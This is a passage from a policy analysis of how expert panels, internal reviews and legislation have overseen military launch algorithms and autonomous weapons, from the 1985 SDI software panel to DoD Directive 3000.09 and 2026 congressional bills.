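Parnas debated panel members Charles Seitz and Danny Cohen at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology later in 1985. Bowyer (2002), in *"Star Wars" Revisited*, a guide to teaching the debate, judges that Seitz did not refute Parnas's technical argument. In Bowyer's simplified version, Parnas claimed that nobody could test the system and Seitz replied that engineers could build it. This is slightly unfair to the panel, whose written report does offer a way of testing. However, the method cannot rule out a flaw that appears only when many groups face a real enemy together, and the panel admitted that one useful form of coordination, sharing out warheads in mid-flight, would have to rely on simulation.

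Parnas and the panel also disagreed about what counted as success. Parnas started from Reagan's promise to make nuclear weapons obsolete, which required extremely high confidence. The panel did not expect early versions to be nearly perfect, and thought it would be valuable to make Soviet planners unsure that an attack would succeed. In a hypothetical attack with 5,000 warheads, a defence that stopped 90 per cent would let 500 through. Software that performed this well might be good enough to deter the attack, but it would not protect the population.

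The panel left the choice of the system's aim to others. In *Star Wars Software*, Cohen and Seitz replied to critics that proposing national policy was not part of their charter. That was correct, but because the panel stated no aim, an approving authority could take its conclusion that the software was feasible as support for a much more ambitious system than the panel had in mind.

### What the programme did with the advice

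In a February 1986 memorandum, SDIO accepted the panel's central finding, agreeing that battle management could be the "long pole in the tent", the part that would delay everything else. It also quoted the panel's warning against adding software to a finished design. The memorandum is evidence that the panel influenced an official document, but not that any engineer changed a design as a result.

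It is hard to tell how much the panel influenced later activity. The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization's *Report to the Congress on the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1988) has separate sections on battle management and a National Test Bed for simulation. But the Test Bed had already been proposed when the panel met, and the panel had urged SDIO not to confine simulation to it. SDIO had also decided to use red teams before the panel's report came out. The Institute for Defense Analyses' *Innovative science and technology (IST) in support of SDI (Strategic Defense Initiative)* summarises workshops held in 1987 and 1988 that dealt with some of the same problems, including systems that keep working despite faults. The panel may have influenced these workshops, or the problems may simply have been obvious.

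The United States never built the space-based system, so there is no fielded code to examine for the panel's influence. Events also did not settle whether Parnas or the panel was right.

The panel also advised SDIO to keep a standing group of independent scientists to review plans and monitor progress, and to give each contract a second contractor to check the first one's results. It recommended that outside experts who helped manage the programme be independent of the major contractors. These measures would have come close to the kind of advisory body needed for the development of automated weapons-launch algorithms, but the panel did not propose requiring SDIO to respond to the outside experts' advice.

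Advisers can have interests of their own. In his resignation letter, Parnas told SDIO that it would find experts to disagree with him and that many researchers saw the programme as a "pot of gold". The panel's report recommended new research in many branches of computer science and the hiring of leading scientists as contractors. This does not prove bias, since an honest panel that believed in the project would probably have recommended the same things. But the theory about builders who want to see their weapon fielded also applies, in a weaker form, to experts whose field would receive the money.

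Parnas (1987), in *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors*, said that scientists who doubted Reagan's version of SDI had told him the program was good for their laboratories. He also said he had expected to lose all his military contracts at once after speaking out, but had not. This is some evidence that dissent did not bring immediate punishment, though he was already well known and worked at a university. He also recalled reviewing a new computer design for the Navy in 1971 and finding it inept. By his own account, he and scientists at the Naval Research Laboratory needed several years to convince senior officers, because contractors and civil servants had tied their careers to the project.

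### A second panel, working for Congress

Congress ordered a separate study of SDI from its own science advisory agency, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), and specifically asked whether the software requirements could be met. The agency's staff wrote the report with help from an 18-member panel that included physicists, company executives, a specialist in Soviet affairs, and both Parnas and Seitz. SDIO's chief scientist attended as an invited observer.

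The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988) concludes that producing dependable software would be a "formidable challenge" because it would be hard to test realistically. It accepts Parnas's main objection but does not adopt his claim that the software could never be trusted. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988), the study also raises the possibility that the software would fail the first and only time anyone used it. *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, rejects the finding that the system would be unreliable.

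The agency's wider access to secrets made its findings harder to publish. The agency delivered a classified report in August 1987, but negotiations with the Pentagon delayed the public version until May 1988. Even then, the Pentagon refused to clear the last three chapters, on how an enemy might defeat the system. The agency protested that the chapters contained nothing useful to an adversary and that withholding them "stifles rational public debate". The Eastport panel avoided this problem by keeping secrets out of its joint discussions.

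Historical research suggests that the mix of disciplines mattered. *Disciplining Technopolitics* finds that experts from different disciplines drew attention to different aspects of SDI. Physicists analysed idealised systems. *Speaking as scientists* adds that computer professionals concentrated on complexity and on how people produce such systems. A panel of physicists might therefore have checked whether a laser could destroy a missile but paid little attention to whether anyone could write the program to aim it. This is evidence that a mixed panel asks more questions, but it does not show that the final design is better.

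Some questions lay outside both fields. Safeguard, an earlier American missile defence system, used nuclear-tipped interceptors. Parnas recalled that its designers could not say when an interception would take place over Canada, because the software ignored the border. The border did not affect whether an interceptor hit its target, but a diplomat or a Canadian would have wanted to know where the nuclear explosions would occur. Parnas is again the only source, but the example shows how leaving something out of a specification can settle a question of values.

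### Reviews of nuclear safeguards

Neither SDI panel examined the controls on American nuclear weapons. In 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney appointed an advisory committee to do so, chaired by Jeane Kirkpatrick, a political scientist and former ambassador to the United Nations. He asked it whether "fail-safe" measures, the devices and procedures that prevent accidental or unauthorised use, were strong enough. The committee reported in 1992. Much of its work remains secret, so outsiders cannot tell how closely it examined software or how many of its recommendations the Pentagon followed.

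During the 1990s the Navy fitted its missile submarines with a coded control that prevented a crew from launching without a code from outside the vessel. This change is often linked to the committee. If the committee's advice was the cause, this is a rare example of an expert panel changing the design of a nuclear launch system. The change concerned who could carry out a launch and did not alter the software that estimates whether an attack is under way.

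Congress called for a new independent review in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2022. In its nuclear policy review that year, the Pentagon promised to commission one covering nuclear weapons, command and control, and attack-warning systems. Warning software is much closer to a launch algorithm than the locks on submarines are. However, the Pentagon has disclosed little about the reviewers or their findings, and because of secrecy the public cannot tell whether the review changed any code.

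### The Defense Innovation Board's principles

In October 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside advisers drawn largely from technology companies and universities, proposed five principles for the Pentagon's use of AI: that it be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The board spent 15 months consulting experts, officials and the public. The Pentagon had asked it for general principles, not for a review of a particular weapon.

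The Pentagon adopted the five principles in February 2020, with some changes to the wording. The board had proposed that the Pentagon take deliberate steps to "avoid" unintended bias, and the adopted version uses "minimize". Under the board's "governable" principle, people or machines would be able to switch off systems that showed unintended "escalatory" behaviour. The final text refers to unintended behaviour in general and omits "escalatory", the word in the principles that had come closest to a warning about accidental war.

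This clearly affected written policy, and the effect grew in 2023, when the Pentagon's revised directive on autonomous weapons required AI in such weapons to be consistent with the principles. An effect on code is harder to find. In *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz, Young and colleagues (2021) call the adoption a critical step but write that such principles can be difficult to turn into concrete action. Horvitz served on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body whose 15 members approved an earlier version of the paper's guidance. Because he and his colleagues supported the principles, their caution is more persuasive than an opponent's would be.

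Two missile-defence programs could satisfy the principles with very different launch thresholds. One might fire at a 90 per cent probability of attack and the other at 99.9 per cent, yet both could have a responsible officer, a documented design, thorough tests and an off switch. Horvitz and colleagues come closer to addressing the threshold when they recommend checking how a system's technical objectives and trade-offs express the values behind them. An engineer following that advice would have to state the ratio of harms on which the threshold is based.

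The principles have outlasted the board's membership, since the Pentagon dismissed the members of its advisory boards in 2025.

### British, French and NATO bodies

The British Ministry of Defence set up an AI ethics panel with members from universities, industry, civil society and the armed forces. A senior ministry official chaired it, which made it less independent than its outside members might suggest. The panel had only an advisory role. The ministry consulted it on the five ethical principles in its June 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, the reduction of bias and harm, and reliability. In December 2023 a House of Lords committee urged the ministry to publish the panel's minutes and to let it examine how the armed forces applied the principles to weapons. That recommendation suggests that the panel had worked mainly on policy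 and had no regular role in checking particular systems.

French defence minister Florence Parly established a defence ethics committee in January 2020, with 18 civilian and military members from fields including law, medicine, philosophy and engineering. She asked it about autonomy in lethal weapons, and it published its opinion in April 2021. The committee rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons, which could alter their own rules of operation without human approval. It accepted weapons with some autonomous functions, provided that commanders kept control of them.

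The French government has since used this distinction in international talks on autonomous weapons, so the committee affected the language of official policy. Its influence on the policy itself is less certain, because Parly had announced in 2019 that France would not build fully autonomous weapons. The distinction would also permit many launch algorithms, including software that automatically fires a ship's gun under fixed rules it does not rewrite, and software that recommends a nuclear launch to a president but does not fire.

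NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, which defence ministers established in October 2022, had the most practical task, which was to produce a certification standard by the end of 2023. Companies and military institutions could use the standard to check AI systems against the alliance's principles of responsible use. Member governments nominate the board's members, so it resembles a committee of national representatives more than a panel of independent experts. Certification could affect design if a government refused to buy uncertified systems. A voluntary standard would have less influence, and a state could always exempt its nuclear forces.

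None of these three bodies is publicly known to have changed the code of a launch system. Such a change might well be secret, so the lack of a public record is weak evidence that they had no effect. But their published tasks concerned principles, opinions and standards, and none required them to inspect a launch program before a ministry approved it. Public documents also don't clearly show how active each body was in 2026.

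| Body | Members and access | Output | Effect on written policy | Effect on code or design | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDI computing panel, 1985 | Mostly computing specialists; met managers and contractors; unclassified | Decentralised architecture | SDIO endorsed its main finding | None traceable; system never built | Ended |
| OTA study, 1986–88 | Mixed technical panel; classified access | Report on feasibility | Informed Congress | None traceable | Ended; OTA closed in 1995 |
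| Fail-safe committee, 1990–92 | Outside advisers; classified access | Mostly secret report | Largely secret | Possibly coded controls on submarines | Ended |
| Fail-safe review ordered for 2022 | Not public | Not public | Unknown | Unknown | Unclear |
| Defense Innovation Board, 2019 | Technology and academic figures; no specific weapon | Five AI principles | Pentagon adopted them with changes | None traceable | Members dismissed in 2025 |
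| UK AI ethics panel | Mixed; official in the chair; access to draft policy | Advice on principles | Contributed to 2022 policy | None public | Unclear |
| French defence ethics committee | 18 civilians and officers; access not public | Opinion on lethal autonomy | Supplied a distinction used in talks | None public | Unclear |
| NATO review board | Government nominees; access not public | Work on a certification standard | Intended to apply NATO principles | None public | Unclear |

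## Official records of internal weapons review

Defence ministry officials can read a secret design and refuse to approve it, which outside panels usually cannot do. Internal review is therefore the main alternative to an outside advisory body. The United States has published detailed rules for reviewing autonomous weapons but has disclosed little about how it applies them.

The rules are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in November 2012. The account below follows the January 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). President Trump ordered an update in June 2026, so some details may have changed.

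### Which weapons need senior approval

Like the 2026 Senate bill, the directive defines a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, even if an operator can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may still find and rank them and time the shot.

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The directive exempts four kinds of weapon:

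1. Semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode.
2. Operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed vessels and vehicles, or installations with people in them, against sudden or massed attacks. Their targets must be equipment, such as missiles, and not people.
3. Operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels against equipment.
4. Weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

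The table applies these rules to several kinds of launch algorithm. The classifications are inferences from the directive's wording, not Pentagon rulings.

| System | Likely category | Senior approval |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun, such as Phalanx, in automatic mode | Supervised defence of a crewed ship | Exempt |
| Missile defence battery, such as Patriot, in automatic mode | Supervised defence of an installation | Exempt, if used for local defence |
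| Gun that defends a base against drones | Supervised defence of an installation | Exempt |
| Drone that selects and attacks its own targets | Autonomous weapon | Required twice |
| Software that launches nuclear missiles by itself | Autonomous weapon | Required twice |
| Missile-warning computers, or software that advises the president | Probably not a weapon | Outside the directive |

Most launch algorithms now in service therefore seem to need no senior approval. That makes sense for a ship under missile attack, but the exemption depends on how the armed forces intend to use a weapon, not on how it might fail. A battery built to intercept missiles would still be exempt even if its software sometimes misidentified aircraft as missiles, as Patriot's did in 2003.

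Exempt weapons must still pass the Pentagon's ordinary testing and legal reviews. The directive also requires the Pentagon's acquisition chief to ensure that programmes document why a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding. An auditor could use these documents to check whether programmes were applying the exemptions too broadly.

### The two approvals

A weapon needs approval from three officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. Any one of the three can stop a weapon by withholding approval.

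The first review comes later than its name suggests, because formal development begins only after engineers have finished and reviewed a preliminary design. By then the programme office has set its requirements, and the contractor has probably chosen the basic architecture. The officials can still refuse approval, but changing the design has become more expensive.

Before development, reviewers verify that the design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", keeps each engagement within the time and area the commander intended, and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also check the test plans and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they check the test results and verify that trained operators can understand the controls, that engineers can quickly correct unintended behaviour, and that someone will monitor changes in the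 weapon's data and surroundings.

The word "appropriate" can be interpreted in many ways. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that human judgement can consist of a broad decision about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not mean manual control of it.

Neither list directs the officials to ask how probable an attack must be before the software fires. The directive calls for reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives" and adds that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never firing. That is reasonable, and the under secretary for research and engineering oversees the setting of minimum standards for risk and reliability. But the directive contains no figure and does not require anyone to state the ratio of harms used to set one.

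### The working group behind the officials

The Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group supports three senior officials, who can hardly inspect a program themselves. The under secretary for policy appoints its chair. Its members represent the policy, acquisition and research offices, the Pentagon's General Counsel, its Chief Digital and AI Officer and its operational test office. Four more members come from the Joint Staff, where they handle strategy, communications and cyber, resources, and law.

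The group's task is to help the approving officials consider "the full range of relevant DoD interests". If a service asks, the group also advises whether a weapon needs senior approval and what problems the review might raise. A programme office can therefore get advice before the first hold point, while changes are still cheap, but it does not have to ask for it.

This membership provides much of the varied expertise that a launch algorithm requires. However, the directive assigns seats by office, so it does not guarantee a specialist in, say, human error or radar physics. Every member must be a government employee or an active-duty member of the armed forces. This rule excludes contractors with a financial interest in the weapon, but it also excludes independent university scientists. The members may also rely on the same simulations and intelligence as the programme office, which makes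 shared errors more likely.

The operational test office probably has the strongest claim to independence within the group, because its job is to find out whether weapons work, but it is still part of the department that wants the weapon. The directive also does not require the approving officials to respond if they reject the group's advice.

Responsibilities overlap most in the office of the under secretary for research and engineering, who sets research priorities for autonomy, oversees developmental testing and is one of the three officials who approve formal development. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 audit, reports that the Chief Digital and AI Officer, who monitors AI in autonomous weapons, has also reported to this under secretary since August 2025. The officer previously reported directly to the deputy secretary of defence. Some analysts feared that the move would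 create new bureaucratic barriers to fielding AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*. The move could also complicate weapons review, because an officer who doubts an algorithm may now have to contradict a superior who supports it. The under secretary still cannot approve formal development without the agreement of the other two officials.

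### Changed algorithms and urgent waivers

An approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved and take it outside the scope of their approval. The review takes place before development and again before fielding. The rule accounts for the risk that the same software can become dangerous in a different war. It does not cover exempt weapons, although commanders must obtain specific approval before using one outside its exemption.

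"Substantially" has no numerical definition. A contractor who lowers a launch threshold from 99 to 90 per cent changes one number in the code but allows the weapon to fire on much weaker evidence. The new version clearly falls outside an approval that specified 99 per cent, but if the approval did not mention a threshold, the programme office can argue that the algorithm is essentially the same. The approval document should therefore record the threshold and the conditions under which testers measured the error rate.

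After a weapon's first operational tests, engineers must check that even smaller software changes have not weakened critical safety features, and the director of operational testing can order more extensive tests. The Congressional Research Service gives machine learning as an example of something that could change a weapon's operating state and require new tests. The directive also requires testers to confirm that AI algorithms can be reprogrammed rapidly on new data. Rapid reprogramming helps engineers fix faults, but frequent updates make it harder to know whether the weapon in use still matches the version officials approved.

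The vice chairman or any of the three under secretaries may ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The directive does not define urgency, set an expiry date for the waiver or require a review afterwards. The waiver covers only senior approvals, so the separate rules on testing and legal review still apply.

### How often the Pentagon has used the process

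According to a 2019 US statement, the Pentagon had not yet required any weapon to undergo senior review, seven years after the first directive. This may be because few autonomous weapons were ready for formal development, or because nearly all of them qualified for an exemption. Developers may also have kept a person in charge of selecting targets to avoid the review. In that case, the directive would have changed designs without the officials ever meeting, but the statement alone does not show that this happened.

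There is little later evidence. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing or had developed lethal autonomous weapons. In June a Pentagon official said that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets", according to a Bloomberg report that NDTV published as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. If that is accurate, the review process may still have had few weapons to consider, though secret projects could have gone through it.

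Congress should know more than the public. According to the Congressional Research Service, three recent laws require the defence secretary to do the following:

- notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, and explain the reasons
- send them a comprehensive annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, until the end of 2029
- notify Congress of any waiver

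These laws make it harder to bypass the process unnoticed. But Congress will be told about a waiver, not necessarily what a review would have found. Without published counts of approvals, refusals and design changes, outsiders cannot tell whether internal review improves weapons or just signs off on them.

### The 2026 audit of responsible AI

GAO looked more closely at "Responsible AI", the programme through which the Pentagon applies its ethical principles for AI, in an audit published on 14 October 2026. The directive requires any AI in weapons to comply with the programme's strategy. GAO explains that the Chief Digital and AI Officer provides guidance, which the services and agencies apply to their own projects. In February 2026 officials counted 378 uses of AI across the department.

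Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports from the audit that the officer's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts that month. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was being restructured. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan were unfinished. Three people would struggle even to answer questions about all 378 uses, although the division does not have to inspect every one itself.

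The Responsible AI Working Council, where officials from different parts of the department discuss common problems, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four components told GAO that more collaboration could have helped with difficulties they faced during this gap. After meetings resumed, the council still had no charter setting out its duties or how often it should meet. The gap shows that an internal body can lapse without being abolished, but it is only indirect evidence about weapons reviews because the council is separate from the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group.

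GAO also surveyed officials responsible for ten AI projects, including systems that identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), an NPR report, gives their answers:

| Answer | Officials out of ten |
|---|---|
| The team had identified risks in operational use | 6 |
| The project's requirements were not aligned with the Responsible AI tenets | 4 |
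| Did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment | 3 |

The first answer is not necessarily bad, because a team that looks properly for risks should find some. The other two are more worrying. The directive makes monitoring a condition of fielding for weapons that need senior approval, and officials who do not know whether it will happen have probably not planned for it. But some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten selected projects out of 378 cannot give a reliable rate for the whole department. Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, also noted that the tenets come from a memo and are not binding rules.

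GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations but had carried out neither by 22 October. Only eight days had passed, so the delay is weak evidence of its intentions. The officials had earlier said they did not expect to fill the posts, which is stronger evidence.

### The June 2026 order to update the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in national security. It orders the defence secretary to issue an update to Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September. The department must then review the directive every year. The new version must account for the rapid development of AI, respect the chain of command and follow the memorandum's general policy.

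That policy could support either a stricter or a looser directive. It calls for faster adoption and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for reliable, controllable systems and rigorous testing. The memorandum does not mention senior review, the exemptions or the working group, so it neither abolishes nor protects them. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) suggests the order could lead to a major change in policy. The privacy group EPIC is blunter in the title of its statement, *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

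It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version. If it has, the defence committees should have received notice and an explanation. The definitions are especially important because they determine which weapons go to review. The Pentagon could keep every step of the review process and still exempt many more weapons by describing them as semi-autonomous. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them.

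The memorandum also requires the government to ensure that no AI supplier can disable, degrade or secretly alter a system on which the armed forces depend, and it directs agencies to end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against the new policy. This protects against one form of single-actor control, in which a supplier could change a launch algorithm or switch it off. But it also weakens a supplier's ability to refuse a use it considers unsafe, which leaves the ministry more responsible for checking itself.

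For nuclear weapons, the most important change may be the repeal of President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 and its associated guidance. A framework issued with the memorandum barred agencies from using AI to remove human control from steps critical to informing and executing the president's nuclear decisions. The repeal presumably covers that framework. Section 1638 remains, but its terms are weaker than the framework's.

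### Faster counter-drone reviews and a new command

Unauthorised drones have been flying over American bases in growing numbers. In late September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an order to speed up the purchase and fielding of weapons against them, and he issued a corrected version on 5 November. Officials must now record any delay or refusal of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the joint task force responsible for such weapons, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

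The corrected order also changes how legal reviews reach the Pentagon's General Counsel. Components now send completed reviews through the task force's own legal adviser instead of a deputy general counsel. The order also drops a sentence that gave that deputy a part in coordinating fielding reviews. Vincent found no official explanation for these changes. The changes do not remove the legal check, because the General Counsel still receives the reviews.

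The record of delays is a useful idea, but it counts only the officials who hold up a weapon and misses those who approve one too quickly, unless an accident follows. An invented example shows why both errors matter. Suppose a base expects one damaging drone attack every two years, and a new weapon would stop half of them. Each month of delay then means about one forty-eighth of an attack that the weapon would have prevented. If a review has a 10 per cent chance of finding a flaw that would otherwise bring down a friendly aircraft, and the two events are equally harmful, the review justifies a delay of almost five months. If the base expects an attack every month, the same review justifies a delay of only six days.

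On 30 September Hegseth also announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November set a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. The Pentagon planned to consult Congress by the end of December on giving the command acquisition powers similar to those of a military service, and to choose a commander by 7 January.

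According to the memo, setting up such a command requires legislation, but the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if none is passed. If the command gained its own acquisition powers, one headquarters could set a weapon's requirements, buy it and use it. That could shorten the time between finding a fault in the field and fixing it. It would also put more of the process under one commander with a strong interest in fielding the weapon. The senior approvals and the operational test office would matter more, since they would be among the few checks outside the command.

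### The case for speed

Hegseth argued in January that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", according to KJZZ. He complained that Pentagon committees work in cycles of months and years. The June memorandum says that competitors are using AI with little regard for human oversight. In April, the military approved revised targeting guidance without announcing it. According to Bloomberg, the guidance says that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

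Three Democratic senators replied in a letter of 21 September that agencies were putting faster adoption and experimentation ahead of effective governance. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI should mean the same thing as AI that works in operations. On this view, testing helps troops learn a system's limits and gives them a reason to trust it. GAO notes that the Pentagon originally presented Responsible AI as a way to speed adoption by overcoming users' hesitation.

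Urgency is an argument for defensive weapons, but a poor reason to weaken the senior review in Directive 3000.09. Most defensive weapons seem to be exempt already, urgent cases can get a waiver, and by 2019 no weapon had gone through the review. Abolishing it would probably save little time, unless many weapons have needed it since. Ordinary procurement, testing and staff shortages are more likely to cause delays, and more reviewers might shorten some of them.

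The April guidance also acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. The division that would naturally help write them has seven vacant posts.

### Legal review under Article 36

Many other states review new weapons because of Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. When a state that has joined the treaty studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, it must determine whether international law would forbid the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol but conducts legal reviews under its own rules. Directive 3000.09 requires them for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including those exempt from senior approval, and for modifications as well as new purchases.

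Sweden began such reviews in 1974, before the protocol existed. It uses a standing delegation whose members have included lawyers, military officers, doctors and weapons engineers. This gives the delegation broader expertise than a purely legal office. A doctor, for example, can judge what injuries a weapon will cause. Defence agencies must submit their projects, and if the delegation finds a legal problem, it can urge them to change the design, restrict how the armed forces will use the weapon or consider a different one.

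The Swedish delegation judges whether a weapon is lawful, but a launch algorithm raises broader questions. Lawyers may find that a ship's gun can distinguish missiles from civilian aircraft well enough to be lawful, yet its threshold for firing could still be a poor choice. Article 36 also lets each state organise its own review and does not require it to publish the result. Sweden has no nuclear weapons, so its experience does not show how well such a body would review nuclear launch software.

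## Proposals for a multidisciplinary advisory body

The recent proposals closest to a body for reviewing launch algorithms concern military AI or autonomous weapons in general. Applying them to launch algorithms extends them beyond their intended scope.

### A consortium for testing standards

In 2025 Simmons-Edler and colleagues called for a voluntary international consortium to write standards for testing AI weapons. Member states would jointly decide what counts as sufficient oversight and revise the standards as new weapons and kinds of failure appeared. The standards would cover how a weapon behaves, how well it must perform in conditions that differ from its training data, and how developers should document failures. Each government would test its own weapons with its own staff, so none would have to show its code to other countries.

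Such a consortium would not need to know any country's launch threshold to publish a good method for measuring how often two sensors make the same mistake. But each state would then be assessing its own system. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also suggest that the consortium could coordinate audits and verify compliance, which would be difficult if its staff never saw the weapons.

Developers can also tune their systems to a published test. According to the same paper, repeated tuning for one setting can make a system perform well there and badly elsewhere. A state could reduce this problem by using the international method with its own secret test cases.

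The consortium would matter mainly for missile defence and conventional weapons. For nuclear weapons, Simmons-Edler and colleagues want a ban on AI making launch decisions, even under human oversight, and either a ban or tight limits on AI that advises on nuclear strategy.

They also suggest that universities consider setting up boards to review the military implications of AI projects, like those that already review biosafety and research on human subjects. These boards might examine an idea years before it was used in a weapon, but they would not have access to the launch software.

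### Researchers in arms control

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, by two scientists at an American national laboratory, proposes networks in which AI researchers would work with military strategists, diplomats and civilian leaders. It mentions as models the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from rival countries have discussed nuclear weapons since the 1950s, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses published research for governments.

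Neither the climate panel nor the Pugwash meetings are a very good model for a body advising on launch algorithms. The climate panel can work from thousands of published studies, but the important evidence about a launch algorithm is secret. A Pugwash-style meeting could still help rival states agree on general rules, such as never acting on a single sensor.

The paper also suggests that AI models could take part in these networks. That would be risky in a review of launch software, because a model trained on the same material as the software might miss the same faults.

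For verification, the paper proposes that states agree on which parts of a military AI system outsiders may inspect, such as its code, training data and logs. It acknowledges that this would be hard. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could measure neutrons to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from the outside, but no comparable measurement shows what an AI system will do. States have also failed for decades to agree on formal verification for the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because so much of the technology has civilian uses.

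The same paper reports a proposal closer to a national advisory body. In 2023 the former secretary of state Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison recommended that Congress establish a commission of AI, military and policy experts. The mix of expertise is suitable, but a commission that disbands after one report cannot keep up with software that changes every few months.

The Dutch government announced the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain in 2023, at the first international summit on responsible military AI. The commission completed its main work in September 2025, when it published its guidance for governments. It could influence what states promise one another, but it had no authority to inspect their launch software.

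### Bills in Congress

American legislators have mostly proposed testing requirements and duties for officials, not new expert bodies. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares six Senate bills and finds that the broader testing clauses do not necessarily specify what to test, what standard to apply or who should do the evaluation. An advisory body could help answer these questions.

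Some of the bills are more specific. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require reviews during development and tests with a realistic number of civilians present. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would require evidence that AI systems used to apply force have error rates no higher than those of trained operators. This standard is sensible only if testers count each kind of error separately. Otherwise, a program that wrongly fired at airliners in four of a thousand decisions would meet the standard if trained operators made five errors in a thousand, even if their only errors were missed drones.

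U.S. Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* contains the strongest check. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would have to certify any weapon that selects and engages targets without human supervision before it could enter service, in effect an internal veto. A separate team would first have to try to deceive and jam the weapon, and testers would have to repeat their work after any significant software update. The director would also publish testing standards within 18 months.

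The bill would create a central record of incidents, modelled on aviation safety reporting, that includes cases where a weapon selected the wrong target but did not fire. Operators could report doubts about a system without fear of reprisal. An advisory body would find these records very useful, because near misses are much more common than accidents. But the bill does not create such a body, and its certification rule would not cover a Patriot-type battery whose operator can veto each shot.

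Much of this is now in the Senate committee's draft defence act for fiscal year 2027. The Arms Control Association reports that the draft largely follows a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed and includes substantial parts of Kelly's, including an incident record. Coons' statement, *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (2026), presents the senators' bill as a guide to rapid adoption that puts safety and the law first. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), Kelly's amendment would in effect override the president's June memorandum by keeping humans involved in decisions to use force.

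A bipartisan House bill would require humans to make the final decision when the armed forces use lethal force, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). A House subcommittee's contribution to the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would abolish the council that oversees military navigation and timing systems and give its duties to one official. The committee complains of neglect and delay, and wants a single person it can hold responsible. These complaints are a fair warning against letting a group manage a programme, but an advisory body would only examine the programme.

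*Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?* (Huber, 2026), a column published on 28 November, describes negotiations over the act's final text as still under way. In December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* cast doubt on whether the act would support the new Autonomous Warfare Command.

Both chambers' bills expire if Congress does not enact a final version before 3 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The Senate bill's rules could still return, because Democrats won both chambers in November and Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee.

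### Where to place the body

A government could place an advisory body in at least five positions. The ratings below are judgements, based partly on how earlier panels and internal reviewers fared.

| Position | Access to secret code and test data | Speed | Independence | Who would listen |
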